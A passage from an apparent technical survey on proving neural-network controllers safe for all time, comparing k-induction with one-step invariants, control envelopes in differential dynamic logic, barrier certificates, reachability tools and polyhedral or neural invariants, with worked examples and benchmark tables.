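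Recurrent controllers raise a further difficulty, because the verifier must determine which combinations of memory values can occur. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that simple ranges for each memory unit admit combinations that no history produces. These combinations can cause false alarms, much like the unreachable starting states in an inductive step. They also note that precise invariants are hard to find for nonlinear networks and that the results are often too conservative.

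Marzari and Marchesini estimate how much of the reachable memory space leads to a bad action, because measuring it exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. They train a classifier on memory values from the controller's own runs, use it to filter random samples, and estimate how many of the remaining samples lead to a bad action. The estimate has a statistical error bound. It can show that bad actions are rare but, unlike an inductive proof, it cannot rule them out.

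## The case for other proofs of safety

Three methods other than k-induction can also guarantee safety for all time. Their queries contain one copy of the controller network, whereas the inductive step of k-induction contains k copies. However, each requires someone to supply a candidate invariant, prove a theorem about the plant or train a second network. Reachability analysis is another alternative, but it usually tracks sets of states only up to a fixed time.

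### One-step invariants checked in parts

A one-step proof must show that no state in a candidate invariant J has a next state outside J. The formula for this check contains the whole network and the whole plant, and Zhou and Tripakis found that no available solver could handle both. The general-purpose solver Z3 can handle the plant but times out on all but small networks. Network verifiers can handle large networks, but the ones they tried could not express x' = x + 0.1·a, which adds the network's input x to a multiple of its output a. These verifiers also had trouble with plants in which a state can have several possible next states.

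Their solution is a bridge, a condition on the state s and the control input u that splits the work between the two solvers:

- The network verifier shows that if s is in J and u = N(s), then s and u satisfy the bridge.
- Z3 shows that if s and u satisfy the bridge, then every possible next state is in J.

Take the two-neuron controller u = max(0, −s − 1) − max(0, s − 1) with the plant s' = s + u, and let J be −3 ≤ s ≤ 3. Simple bounds put u between −2 and 2. This fact alone is not a good enough bridge, because it allows s = 3 together with u = 2, which would lead to 5. But if we split J at 0, then for 0 ≤ s ≤ 3 the control input lies between −2 and 0, so the next state lies between −2 and 3. The other half is a mirror image. The bridge is therefore

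(−3 ≤ s ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ u ≤ 2) or (0 ≤ s ≤ 3 and −2 ≤ u ≤ 0).

Zhou and Tripakis's algorithm finds such bridges automatically. It starts with J as one piece, bounds the output with a network verifier, and uses Z3 to check whether every next state stays in J. If Z3 cannot confirm this, the algorithm cuts the piece in half along every dimension and tries again. If every state in some piece leaves J, it reports that J is not inductive. The splitting could go on forever, but it ended in all of their experiments.

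The experiments use a point that moves through a rectangular region towards a goal. The network reads the position (x, y) and outputs a movement (a, b), and each tick adds a tenth of that movement to the position. The safe region is 0.22 ≤ x ≤ 0.98 and 0.54 ≤ y ≤ 0.98, and the candidate invariant is a slightly smaller box inside it. Each network has two layers:

| Neurons per layer | One formula in Z3 | Split by a bridge |
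|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 s | 0.7 s |
| 56 | 1,204 s | 0.4 s |
| 64 | over an hour | 0.8 s |
| 1,024 | over an hour | 1.9 s |

In a second set of experiments, an unknown factor between 0.5 and 1 scaled each movement. The algorithm proved that the same box is inductive for all nine retrained networks, in at most 5.2 seconds.

In the first set, the algorithm rejected the box for one of the nine networks, which had 128 neurons per layer. The controller may still be safe, since a different invariant might work. Two reachability tools, NNV and JuliaReach, verified the first 50 steps of the same controller.

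The main limitation is that the user has to supply J. In these examples, a box just inside the safe region was nearly always good enough, but Zhou and Tripakis leave the automatic search for candidates to future work. The splitting could also require much more computation in higher dimensions, since halving a box along every dimension gives 4 pieces for two state variables and 4,096 for twelve.

### Proving an envelope of safe decisions

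Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, separate the network from the plant differently. They start with a control envelope, a rule for which control inputs are allowed in each state. A proof shows that every controller that follows the rule is safe for all time, and a network verifier then checks that the network follows it.

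The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that combine discrete decisions with differential equations. It therefore covers what happens between decisions as well as at each one. A user constructs the proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, illustrate the idea with a deliberately simple car. The car must stay at a position p > 0, and its controller can set the velocity v instantly, at least once every T seconds. The envelope allows any v with p + T·v > 0. If p is 2 metres and T is half a second, for example, v must be above −4 metres per second. The position then stays positive until the next decision, because it moves in a straight line from p to at most p + T·v. So p > 0 is an inductive invariant for every controller in the envelope. All that remains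 is to check the network:

if p > 0, then p + T·N(p) > 0.

This query contains one copy of the network and no plant. The vancomycin proof by Sirman and colleagues has the same two parts: a machine-checked theorem about the patient model and a condition on the dose.

#### Cruise control

In the cruise-control example of Teuber and colleagues, one car follows another that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap between them and v the rate at which the gap changes, so v is negative when the car behind is catching up. With a maximum braking strength B, the invariant is p > 0 and 2B·p ≥ v². When it holds, full braking can still prevent a collision.

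The envelope always allows full braking. It allows the car to keep its current speed only if full braking would still be enough T seconds later, that is, if 2B·(p + T·v) > v². Teuber and colleagues set B = 100 and T = 0.1. Suppose the gap p is 50. If it is closing at 90 per second, the gap will be 41 at the next decision and braking will need 90²/200 = 40.5, so the car may keep its speed. If it is closing at 95 per second, the gap will be only 40.5 and braking will need about 45, so the car has to slow down now.

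Ordinary network verifiers cannot handle the v² in these conditions because they accept only linear ones. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a procedure called Mosaic, which encloses each curve between straight-line segments, divides the inputs into regions and passes each region to an ordinary verifier. If the verifier finds a possible violation, Mosaic narrows it down to a region where the network is a single affine map. An exact solver can then decide whether the violation is real without modelling the individual neurons.

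For cruise-control networks, this took 47 to 300 seconds and produced either a proof or a complete list of the regions where the network breaks the rule. A proof holds for a trip of any length, but only if the car in front keeps a constant speed.

#### Collision avoidance

The larger test was an aircraft system that advises pilots to climb or descend, whereas the networks that Bak and Tran studied advise turns. The system's previous advisory determines which network it uses, and each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons. Teuber and colleagues reused an envelope that other researchers had already proved for this problem. They assumed that the other aircraft flies level, and left out the "clear of conflict" advisory.

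Two of the eight networks passed, the ones used after the advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend". Each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six failed, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 separate regions of unsafe decisions. In one example, the advisory changes from climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or more to descending at the same rate, and six seconds later the aircraft are dangerously close.

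Each new advisory determines which network makes the next decision, so the two passes do not make the system safe. The passes also depend on level flight. When Teuber and colleagues let the other aircraft climb or descend, they found violations even for these two networks.

An envelope proof requires someone who can work out and prove the rule, and the network has to be fairly small. The largest that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLU neurons. But the bottleneck they name for further case studies is a shortage of neural controllers that are safe for all time. One of their own controllers, which steered an airship in wind, performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space. Prebet and colleagues likewise found many violations in two highway-driving networks.

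A network that fails can still be useful, because software can check the same rule during operation and replace any forbidden control input with a safe one. This protects the plant without a proof about the network, but a safe input must be available at every decision.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate turns the search for an invariant into a search for a function. In the one-step version, a function B of the state has to meet three conditions, with thresholds β < α:

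- B is at most β in every initial state.
- If B is at most β in one state, it is at most β in the next.
- B is at least α in every unsafe state.

The set of states with B ≤ β is then an inductive invariant. For the vehicle approaching the wall at p = 10, B = p + v is a certificate with β = 10. If B is linear, the invariant has a single flat face, but B can also be a curved function or a neural network.

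*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* describes a neural certificate V that also proves the spacecraft will dock. Its second condition is stricter and requires V to fall by at least a fixed amount ε in the next tick whenever V is at most β and the spacecraft has not docked. V then never rises to α, so the spacecraft never enters an unsafe state. V has a lower limit, so it cannot fall forever, and the spacecraft must eventually dock. The k-induction argument for docking lacked a quantity like V that falls over the whole run.

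#### Training and checking the certificate

The certificate is a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 30 neurons, and the controller has two layers of 20. The research team first trained a controller by itself, then trained both networks together on sample states. The training penalty for a sample is zero if the conditions hold there with a small margin and grows with the size of the violation. For the falling condition, the penalty is

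max(0, δ + ε + V(s') − V(s)),

where δ is the margin. When the total penalty reaches zero, the conditions hold on all the samples but perhaps not between them. The verifier Marabou then searches the whole region for a violation. If it finds one, the team adds nearby states to the samples and trains again. The process ends when Marabou proves that no violation exists, so the final guarantee does not depend on the samples.

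This basic method worked only once in 25 attempts, each with a limit of 12 hours. Fixing V at −10 inside the docking area and at 1.2 in the unsafe region made training easier, because the network no longer had to learn those values. With these values fixed, the method succeeded in all five attempts for starting positions within 2 metres of the other spacecraft along each axis, and in two of five within 3 metres. At 4 and 5 metres, every attempt ran out of time.

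The team reached larger distances with a chain of certificates. The first controller docks from nearby, and each later one starts farther out and only has to bring the spacecraft into the region that the previous certificate covers. Five stages covered starting positions up to 11 metres along each axis and took about 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of five attempts at each stage. The result proves that the spacecraft docks and never exceeds its speed limit.

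This is the most complete proof on the docking problem, but it applies to five small networks trained for the purpose and a rule for switching between them, not to a controller that already exists. The guarantee of arrival also sets only a loose time limit, because ε is 10⁻⁷. If V could fall from 1 to −10, for example, the conditions alone would allow 110 million ticks before docking. In simulations, most of the controllers the team tried docked in 50 to 60 ticks.

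### Why reachability failed on the docking problem

Mandal and colleagues also tried to prove arrival by following sets of states. In forward-tube reachability, they start with a set of positions and velocities and construct a second set that contains every state the spacecraft can reach in k ticks. They repeat this until a set fits inside the docking area, but they could not find a sequence that ended there. Working backwards from the docking area was also difficult, because each earlier set has to be large enough that the sets eventually cover all the starting states.

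Mandal and colleagues divide the positions and velocities into a grid of cells. They draw an arrow from one cell to another if Marabou finds a state in the first that moves into the second. If the arrows never form a cycle and never leave the grid, the spacecraft must end up in the docking area. They found cycles even after they made the cells smaller, and every cell had a path that led out of the grid.

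Many of these paths do not correspond to real flights. An arrow into a cell may end at one state while an arrow out of it starts at another, so no single run has to follow both. For example, under the rule x' = 0.9·x, every run leaves the cell from 1 to 2 within seven ticks. But the state 2 moves to 1.8, so the cell has an arrow to itself, and a path can stay there forever. A certificate avoids this problem because it can assign a different value to each state in the cell. Here, V = x falls by at least 0.1 at every tick that starts in the cell.

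### Following sets for a fixed time

Reachability analysis does better when the only question is whether the system stays safe for a few seconds. A tool starts with a box of initial states and computes a set containing every output the network can produce on that box. It then computes a set containing every state the plant can reach before the next decision, and repeats both steps from that set. If none of the sets of plant states includes an unsafe state, the system is safe for the chosen time.

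The sets have to be slightly too large, and each step starts from the enlarged set of the step before, so the errors accumulate. With the two-neuron controller, using separate ranges for s and u widens the range for s from ±3 to ±5 in one tick, although the true range shrinks to ±1. The next two ticks widen it to ±9 and ±17. The bridge proof used equally crude bounds with one split, yet it proved safety for all time, because each step of an inductive check starts again from J and the errors do not accumulate.

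Real tools limit the growth by tracking how the state and the control input depend on each other, and by splitting the initial box. Even so, in Zhou and Tripakis's first experiment, NNV and JuliaReach each failed to verify 50 steps for two of the controllers, while the one-step proof succeeded for all the controllers in a few seconds.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the current state of these tools. Four of them attempted 12 problems in which a neural network controls a continuous plant. The table shows some of the results for three of the tools, where a time means that the tool proved the property:

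| Problem | Period covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor altitude | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Double pendulum (less robust controller) | 1 s | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
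| Pole on a cart | 10 s | smaller initial set only | unknown | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | unknown | no result | unknown |

Only the cart and docking problems remained unsolved for their full sets of initial states. For some of the other problems, the tools found violations rather than proofs of safety. For aircraft collision avoidance, they also simplified the problem by fixing how the pilot responds to each advisory.

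The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals. Under this assumption, the controller for a single pendulum fails, although the other three tools proved that it works when it reacts at fixed intervals.

None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues reused the 12 problems from 2025, and the returning tools solved essentially the same ones as before, though JuliaReach became much faster on several. Besides network size, the number of decisions can make verification difficult. The controller for the pole on a cart makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds involve 500 passes through the network, and the errors can grow with each pass. Training can also help. The two navigation networks are the same size, but CORA verified the one trained on sets of states about 180 times faster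 than the one trained on single points.

The competition's docking problem differs from the one the certificates solved. The spacecraft starts 70 to 106 metres away along each axis, the network has two layers of 256 neurons, and the task is only to prove that it obeys the speed limit for 40 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear speed limit for the failures, but the spacecraft can also start very close to this limit. At the nearest corner of the starting region, about 99 metres away, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396. JuliaReach proved the property when its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

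Reachability can also help prove safety for all time. If all the states reached at some tick lie inside the initial set, the system will only repeat behaviour the tool has already checked. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) uses finite-time reachable sets to build an invariant set. From any state in this set, some control input keeps the system inside it despite disturbances. The paper then derives a control envelope from the invariant, with a proof in differential dynamic logic. This could remove much of the manual work from the envelope method.

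### What k-induction still offers

Defenders of k-induction can point out that it needs little to get started. An engineer can give the solver the plant, the network and the safety property and try k = 1, 2 and 3. For the vehicle approaching the wall, k = 2 was enough, and nobody had to come up with the inequality p + v ≤ 10. By contrast, Zhou and Tripakis's method requires a candidate invariant, Teuber and colleagues' method requires an envelope that someone has already proved safe, and the docking certificates required extra networks and hours of training.

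k-induction could also rescue a candidate that fails a one-step check. Zhou and Tripakis's algorithm rejected the box for the network with 128 neurons per layer because some states in the box leave it. If no state in the box leads to those states, the proof would succeed at k = 2. They did not try this.

Another advantage is that a counterexample to induction is a run of the controller, which an engineer can watch and try to understand. On the docking problem, Mandal and colleagues changed the reward and retrained the network in response to a run in which the spacecraft drifted away from its target. A counterexample to a certificate is harder to interpret, because it is a state where V does not fall enough, and the fault may lie in V instead of the controller.

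The rival methods also use counterexamples for repair. Certificate training automatically adds them to the training samples, and Mosaic can list every region where a network violates its envelope. A counterexample to induction may also be a state the system can't reach, in which case there is nothing to repair.

Researchers have tried both k-induction and certificates on similar controllers only for the docking problem, where the certificates proved more. k-induction covered a larger area with a single controller, but it proved neither arrival nor compliance with the speed limit. The two methods can also be combined. A k-inductive barrier certificate relaxes the one-step condition, which allows simpler functions.

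## Whether a polyhedral invariant exists and can be found

A polyhedral invariant can help the inductive step only if the closed loop has one that excludes the states that make the step fail. A tool then has to find that invariant and prove that it is inductive. Most existence results in control theory are for loops without a neural network, while the work on neural controllers is mainly about finding invariants.

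### Stable linear loops

A loop whose next state is a fixed matrix times the current one, s' = As, is stable if every run converges to the origin. One way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the origin, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. The states where V is at most some constant c form an invariant set, because V never increases. If V is the maximum of finitely many linear functions, this set is a polyhedron.

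*Computing control invariant sets is easy* (2017) credits Blanchini and coauthors with showing that a polyhedral Lyapunov function exists exactly when a linear system is stable, even if the entries of the system matrix A are uncertain within known limits. Every stable linear loop therefore has a bounded polyhedral invariant around the origin. Scaling up this invariant can make it contain any bounded set of initial states, but it may then also contain bad states.

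For example, suppose each tick turns the state (x, y) by 45 degrees around the origin and multiplies its distance from the origin by 0.9:

x' = 0.636·(x − y),  y' = 0.636·(x + y)

The safety property, |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1, describes a box that is not invariant, because its corner (1, 1) moves to (0, 1.27). Cutting off the corners with |x − y| ≤ 1.571 and |x + y| ≤ 1.571 gives an octagon. In the octagon, x' is at most 0.636·1.571 = 1, and x' − y' = −1.273·y is at most 1.273. The bounds for the other faces follow in the same way, so the octagon is inductive.

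*Invariance Conditions for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2016) gives the general test. A polyhedron Gs ≤ b is invariant under s' = As if and only if some matrix H with no negative entries satisfies HG = GA and Hb ≤ b. Each row of H combines inequalities about the current state into one about the next state. For x' ≤ 1, the row multiplies the inequality x − y ≤ 1.571 by 0.636. Linear programming can find H or show that none exists, so a candidate is easy to check when the loop is linear.

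The octagon contains exactly the states that are in the box now and will still be there one tick later. Two ticks turn the box by 90 degrees and shrink it to 81% of its width, so the result fits inside the original box. k-induction can therefore prove the property at k = 2 without being given the octagon. The same argument works for every stable linear loop whose safe region is a bounded polyhedron with the origin inside. After some number of ticks T, the loop maps the whole region into itself, so T good states in a row guarantee that the next state is also good. The starting states of these T-state runs form a polyhedral invariant.

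With a ReLU controller, this argument applies only while the on-off pattern of the neurons stays fixed. For example, the earlier loop x' = 0.5·x + 0.5·ReLU(3x − 2) is stable near 0, but states above 1 diverge. Still, polyhedra can suit piecewise-linear loops better than smooth curves. *Learning fixed-complexity polyhedral Lyapunov functions from counterexamples* (2022) describes a piecewise-linear damped oscillator that has a polyhedral Lyapunov function but no polynomial one.

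### A loop that turns without shrinking

If a closed loop rotates the state while shrinking it, the invariant may need more faces when the shrinking is slower. A regular polygon with m sides contains a disc whose radius is cos(π/m) times the distance from the centre to a corner. If each time step multiplies the state's distance from the centre by at most cos(π/m), the rotated polygon fits inside this disc, and therefore inside the original polygon, whatever the angle. Seven sides are enough for a factor of 0.9, but the same argument requires 23 for 0.99 and 71 for 0.999.

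At a factor of 1, the loop only turns the state. A regular octagon is still invariant if each tick makes one eighth of a full turn. But if the turn is an irrational fraction of a full turn, no bounded polygon with an interior is invariant:

1. Turning preserves area, so a polygon that moves into itself must cover itself exactly.
2. Each corner therefore lands on a corner.
3. The polygon has finitely many corners, so every corner must eventually return to where it started.
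4. An irrational turn never brings a point back, unless the point is the origin.

A finite union of polygons fails for the same reason. The only invariant unbounded polyhedron is the whole plane, which excludes no states. But a disc around the origin is invariant.

Suppose this loop starts within distance 1 of the origin and has to keep |x| and |y| at or below 1.5. The property is true, and the disc x² + y² ≤ 1 proves it in one step, but k-induction alone fails at every k. The predecessors of a bad state on the x-axis, just beyond 1.5, are all at the same distance from the origin as that state, but none of them lies on an axis, because the turn is irrational. At that distance, only states very close to an axis are bad. So for any k, the last k predecessors are good if the bad state is close enough to 1.5. No polyhedral invariant can exclude these predecessors, so the combined method fails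 too.

A controller normally damps the motion, so a closed loop whose state rotates without contracting is an edge case. Lightly damped loops are more common, and proving them safe may require a polyhedron with many faces or a large k.

### States on both sides of a forbidden region

Convexity causes a different failure, which already affected some of the C programs. The system x' = −x, started at x = 1, alternates between 1 and −1, so it never enters the unsafe region |x| < 0.5. But every convex set that contains both 1 and −1 also contains the unsafe state 0. A robot that may pass an obstacle on either side can have the same problem.

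k-induction proves this example at k = 1 without an invariant. If |x| ≥ 0.5 holds now, it holds after the sign changes. The safe region consists of two separate pieces, but the inductive step can assume the property in any form the solver accepts. The convexity limit matters when the property is not inductive and the missing fact is itself non-convex. A union of polyhedra can express such a fact, at the cost of more cases to check.

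### The triangle around a ReLU

Even if a suitable invariant exists, a tool may not find it. *Learning fixed-complexity polyhedral Lyapunov functions from counterexamples* proves that finding a polyhedral Lyapunov function with a fixed number of linear pieces is NP-hard for linear systems that switch between modes, even with two pieces. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) prove more broadly in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* that, for closed loops of piecewise-linear plants and networks, no algorithm can decide every property that has no time limit, so a search must sometimes give up or run forever.

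A tool can also reject a correct candidate because its bounds on the network are too loose. Many bounds come from enclosing each neuron in a triangle. Let y = max(0, z), where z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. An exact description uses a variable a that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

The first and third conditions force y = 0 when a = 0, and the second and fourth force y = z when a = 1. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) uses this encoding for mixed-integer linear programming, optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. The number of on-off patterns again makes the problem hard.

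A cheaper method lets a take any value between 0 and 1. The third condition then requires a to be at least y/u. The fourth is easiest to meet when a is as small as possible, so we can set a = y/u. This gives

y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

This line and the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph on [l, u]. On [−1, 1] the upper bound is y ≤ (z + 1)/2, so at z = 0 the triangle allows outputs of up to 0.5, although the true output is 0.

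This error can be enough to ruin a proof. Consider the loop

x' = 3·(x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)).

Since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x for every x, the next state is always 0, so [−1, 1] is an invariant. Suppose the tool replaces each ReLU with its own triangle. At x = 0, the first triangle allows ReLU(x) = 0 and the second allows ReLU(−x) = 0.5, which gives x' = 3·0.5 = 1.5. Over all of [−1, 1], the triangles allow x' to range from −1.5 to 1.5, so the tool cannot confirm that the next state stays in [−1, 1].

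A larger interval does not help, because on [−c, c] the bound is 1.5·c. The triangles cannot prove invariance for any bounded interval with 0 in its interior, although every such interval is invariant. The proof fails because the bounds treat the two neurons separately, even though the neurons are never both on.

Splitting on the sign of x restores the proof, because neither case needs a triangle. For x between 0 and 1, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0, so x' = 3·(x − x + 0) = 0. For x between −1 and 0, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so x' = 3·(x − 0 − x) = 0. One split is enough here, but each further split can double the number of cases.

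Hosseini and colleagues give a similar example with a small recurrent network, whose output feeds back into itself. Simple bounds allow the output to reach 1, 2 and 3 in successive steps, although the true output is always 0. Their tool uses bounds to find neurons that are always on or always off and replaces them with linear functions before calling the exact solver. On a simulated lunar lander with two recurrent layers of 32 units, this reduced the time to check a ten-step property from 1,392 to 396 seconds.

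### Template polyhedra

Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, build invariants for neural controllers from template polyhedra. The user fixes the directions of the faces, and the tool computes how far out each face has to be. It starts with the initial states and works forward:

1. For each polyhedron in the current set and each action the network can choose, a mixed-integer solver finds the farthest the next state can go in every template direction. These distances define a new polyhedron.
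2. If a new polyhedron touches a bad state, the tool stops without an answer.
3. If all the new polyhedra lie inside the union of the earlier ones, the union is an invariant and the controller is safe for all time.
4. Otherwise the tool repeats the process from the new polyhedra.

The result is a union, so it does not have to be convex, unlike the polyhedral invariants that PIPS derives for C programs. But the procedure may never terminate, and whether it does often depends on the choice of directions.

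In the cruise-control example, a car follows another that drives at 28 metres per second. A box limits each car's position separately but does not directly limit the gap between them, so the analysis wrongly predicts a collision. An octagon does limit the gap, but it also limits how far the cars have travelled. That distance keeps growing, so later polyhedra never fit inside earlier ones. Bacci and colleagues therefore designed a template with faces for the gap, the difference in speed, the leading car's speed and the following car's acceleration. It leaves the cars' absolute positions unbounded.

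They tested 39 controllers on three problems, and trained every network without regard to the later proof. The networks have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, or 32 for the bouncing ball, and each proof had a limit of 300 seconds:

| Problem | State variables | Template | Controllers proved safe | Average number of polyhedra | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 2 | box | 11 of 11 | 477 | 40 s |
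| Bouncing ball | 2 | octagon | 11 of 11 | 411 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact readings | 6 | custom | 20 of 22 | 610 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, noisy readings | 6 | custom | 5 of 22 | 337 | 124 s |
| Pole on a cart, 0.001 s ticks | 4 | custom | 4 of 6 | 18 | 67 s |
| Pole on a cart, 0.02 s ticks | 4 | custom | 3 of 6 | 125 | 174 s |

These proofs hold for all time and cover networks not designed for verification. Neither the k-induction experiments nor the certificates achieved this on the docking problem. But an engineer had to design the template for two of the three problems. For the pole on a cart, boxes and octagons failed on every controller, and the custom template is an octagon over the pole's angle and angular velocity that ignores the cart.

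Bacci and colleagues' method gives no answer when a polyhedron touches a bad state, whether or not a real run can reach that state. They interpret the drop from 20 to 5 under noisy readings as a loss of safety, but the method does not support this conclusion, since some of the other 17 controllers may be safe.

Assuming the union of 610 polyhedra in k-induction would split the inductive step into up to 610 cases. The step would also be unnecessary, because the union already proves the property.

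The researchers left automatic refinement of their abstractions to future work. A follow-up study, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022), uses template polyhedra for controllers that choose actions at random. It bounds the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps and does not construct an invariant.

### Searching from both ends

Hosseini and colleagues avoid having to choose directions by keeping an exact description of the reachable states, at least for piecewise-linear systems. One search grows a set from the initial states until another step adds no new states. The second starts from every possible state and applies the step repeatedly until all remaining states are good. It resembles an inductive step that does not assume good states along the way. In both cases, the tool also checks the first steps from the initial states.

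Both searches were applied to recurrent controllers that balance a pole on a cart, using piecewise-linear approximations of the equations of motion. The pole had to stay within an angle limit of 4.5, 6, 9 or 18 degrees. A controller with two layers of 16 units passed at all four limits, taking 5 to 12 seconds for each. A controller with one layer of 16 units failed at all four within three seconds.

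A controller with one layer of 32 units was harder to verify. The tool proved the 4.5-degree limit in 41 seconds but timed out after 10,000 seconds at 6 and 18 degrees. A pole that never leans more than 4.5 degrees also never leans more than 6 or 18, so the first proof settles those two cases, and the timeouts reflect the difficulty of the search rather than a fault in the controller.

### Checking a polytope one face at a time

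When time is continuous, a polytope (a bounded polyhedron) is invariant if the state never moves outwards at any point on its faces, so a tool only has to examine the boundary. *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) uses interval analysis to bound the velocity of the state on each face of a box. A box in n dimensions has 2n faces, so the calculation is short even for large n.

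As with the two-neuron controller, separate ranges for the state and the control input are too loose. Suppose x changes at the rate x + u, and the network computes u = −2x. On [−1, 1], the range of u is [−2, 2], which on its own would allow a state at x = 1 to move outwards at speed 3. If the tool keeps the line u = −2x, it finds that this state moves inwards at speed 1. Harapanahalli and colleagues obtain such lines from a network verifier. They then follow a single trajectory of the box's faces to find a family of nested invariant boxes, and demonstrate the method on a system with eight state variables.

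Many physical systems have no invariant box. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, explain why using an object with position p and velocity v that responds to a force. In the box |p| ≤ 1, |v| ≤ 1, an object at p = 1 with v = 1 is moving outwards. A force can only change its velocity, so the object leaves the box whatever the controller does.

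Adding the sloping faces |p + v| ≤ 1 solves the problem. At p = 1, the velocity must now be zero or negative. With the force −2p − 3v, the state never moves outwards at the other faces either. For instance, at v = 1, p lies between −1 and 0, so the force is between −3 and −1.

To check such a polytope, Harapanahalli and Coogan treat p + v as a third coordinate. The polytope then becomes a slice of a cube, so the tool can use its method for boxes. The tool discards combinations of coordinates in which the third is not the sum of the first two.

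The check is fast enough to run during training. The user chooses a polytope, and training adds a penalty for every face where the bounds allow the state to move outwards. Training stops when the check succeeds on every face. For a model of a Segway with three state variables and 2% uncertainty in its physical parameters, the process took 150 seconds, including 139 seconds of setup. An earlier method, FI-ODE, took 2,758 seconds because it samples points along the boundary of a curved set. But the new polytope has about a hundredth of the volume of FI-ODE's set, so the guarantee covers far fewer starting states. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect their polytope is smaller because their method keeps it fixed during training.

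They also trained controllers for a line of vehicles, which gives some idea of how the method scales:

| Vehicles | State variables | Setup | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 36 s | 7 s |
| 10 | 20 | 64 s | 58 s |
| 16 | 32 | 128 s | 170 s |
| 22 | 44 | 264 s | 408 s |
| 28 | 56 | 478 s | 1,040 s |

This example has 56 state variables, far more than the other neural-control examples here, and the result holds under disturbances of up to 10% in each vehicle's acceleration. However, the vehicles share one small network with six inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Each vehicle has its own six-sided polygon, so the polytope has a simple, repeated structure. The training also aimed only for invariance. It is therefore unclear how well the method would work for a large network that takes all 56 variables as input and performs a demanding task.

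These results also assume that the controller reacts continuously. A digital controller holds its output until the next tick, and the state could cross a face of the polyhedron before then. This assumption changed the outcome for the single pendulum in the 2026 competition.

High dimension is less of an obstacle when there is no network. *Computing control invariant sets in high dimension is easy* (2018) computes polyhedral control invariant sets for a linear plant with 30 state variables and 15 control inputs. From every state in a control invariant set, some control input keeps the system inside the set. This is a weaker requirement than invariance under a particular controller, because the input need not be the one a trained network would choose.

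### Controllers that cannot leave a union of polyhedra

A control-invariant set is useful if the controller is built to keep the state inside it. ShardNet does this for unions of polyhedra by correcting the output of an ordinary network. At each tick, it computes which control inputs would keep the next state in the union. If the network's output is not one of these inputs, ShardNet replaces it with a nearby one that is.

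Consider the plant x' = x + u, where x must stay in [−2, −0.5] or [0.5, 2]. At x = 1, the control input u must lie in [−3, −1.5] or [−0.5, 1]. If the network outputs u = −0.8, the next state is 0.2, which is forbidden. The nearest allowed input is −0.5, which moves the state to 0.5.

When there are many polyhedra, a second network estimates which one is nearest. If the estimate is wrong, the correction may be larger than necessary, but the result is still safe. Safety therefore does not depend on the weights of either network, so training can be aimed at performance.

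Chung and Kousik tested this on an object with a position and a velocity and a safe set of two polyhedra. The controller had one hidden layer of three neurons and was trained to imitate a simple control rule. With ordinary training, the controller imitated the rule almost perfectly, but the object often left the safe set. A method that repairs a network after training made the controller safe, with an error of 0.8. ShardNet was safe from the start and reached an error of 0.3.

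ShardNet assumes that the union is control invariant, so someone still has to find a union with that property. Chung and Kousik say that this requirement limits ShardNet and similar methods to simple systems in practice. The controller must also solve a small optimisation problem at every decision. Because the correction becomes part of the controller, ShardNet cannot certify an existing network without the correction.

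### Invariants that are networks

A tool can train a second network V instead of choosing faces, as in the docking certificates, and use the states where V(s) ≤ 0 as the invariant. If V uses ReLU, this set is also a union of polyhedra, but training determines where the faces go.

A small network can describe thousands of polyhedra. Chung and Kousik trained invariants with one hidden layer of 64 neurons for the object with a position and a velocity. Their networks take both the state and the control input. Converting three of these networks into explicit polyhedra produced between 5,325 and 13,251 pieces. That is too many to choose by hand, and checking them one by one would be slow.

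The check is harder, however. It must establish that V(s) ≤ 0 implies V(s') ≤ 0, so the query contains two copies of V as well as the controller.

Loose bounds can also damage a neural invariant during training. An earlier repair method treated every possible violation as real and changed the network to remove it. When the violation was a false alarm, this shrank the safe set unnecessarily. Chung and Kousik first use an exact solver to determine whether each violation is real. If it isn't, they tighten the check and leave the invariant unchanged. Their method needed 113 rounds of repair, compared with 444 for the earlier one, and produced a safe set three times as large.

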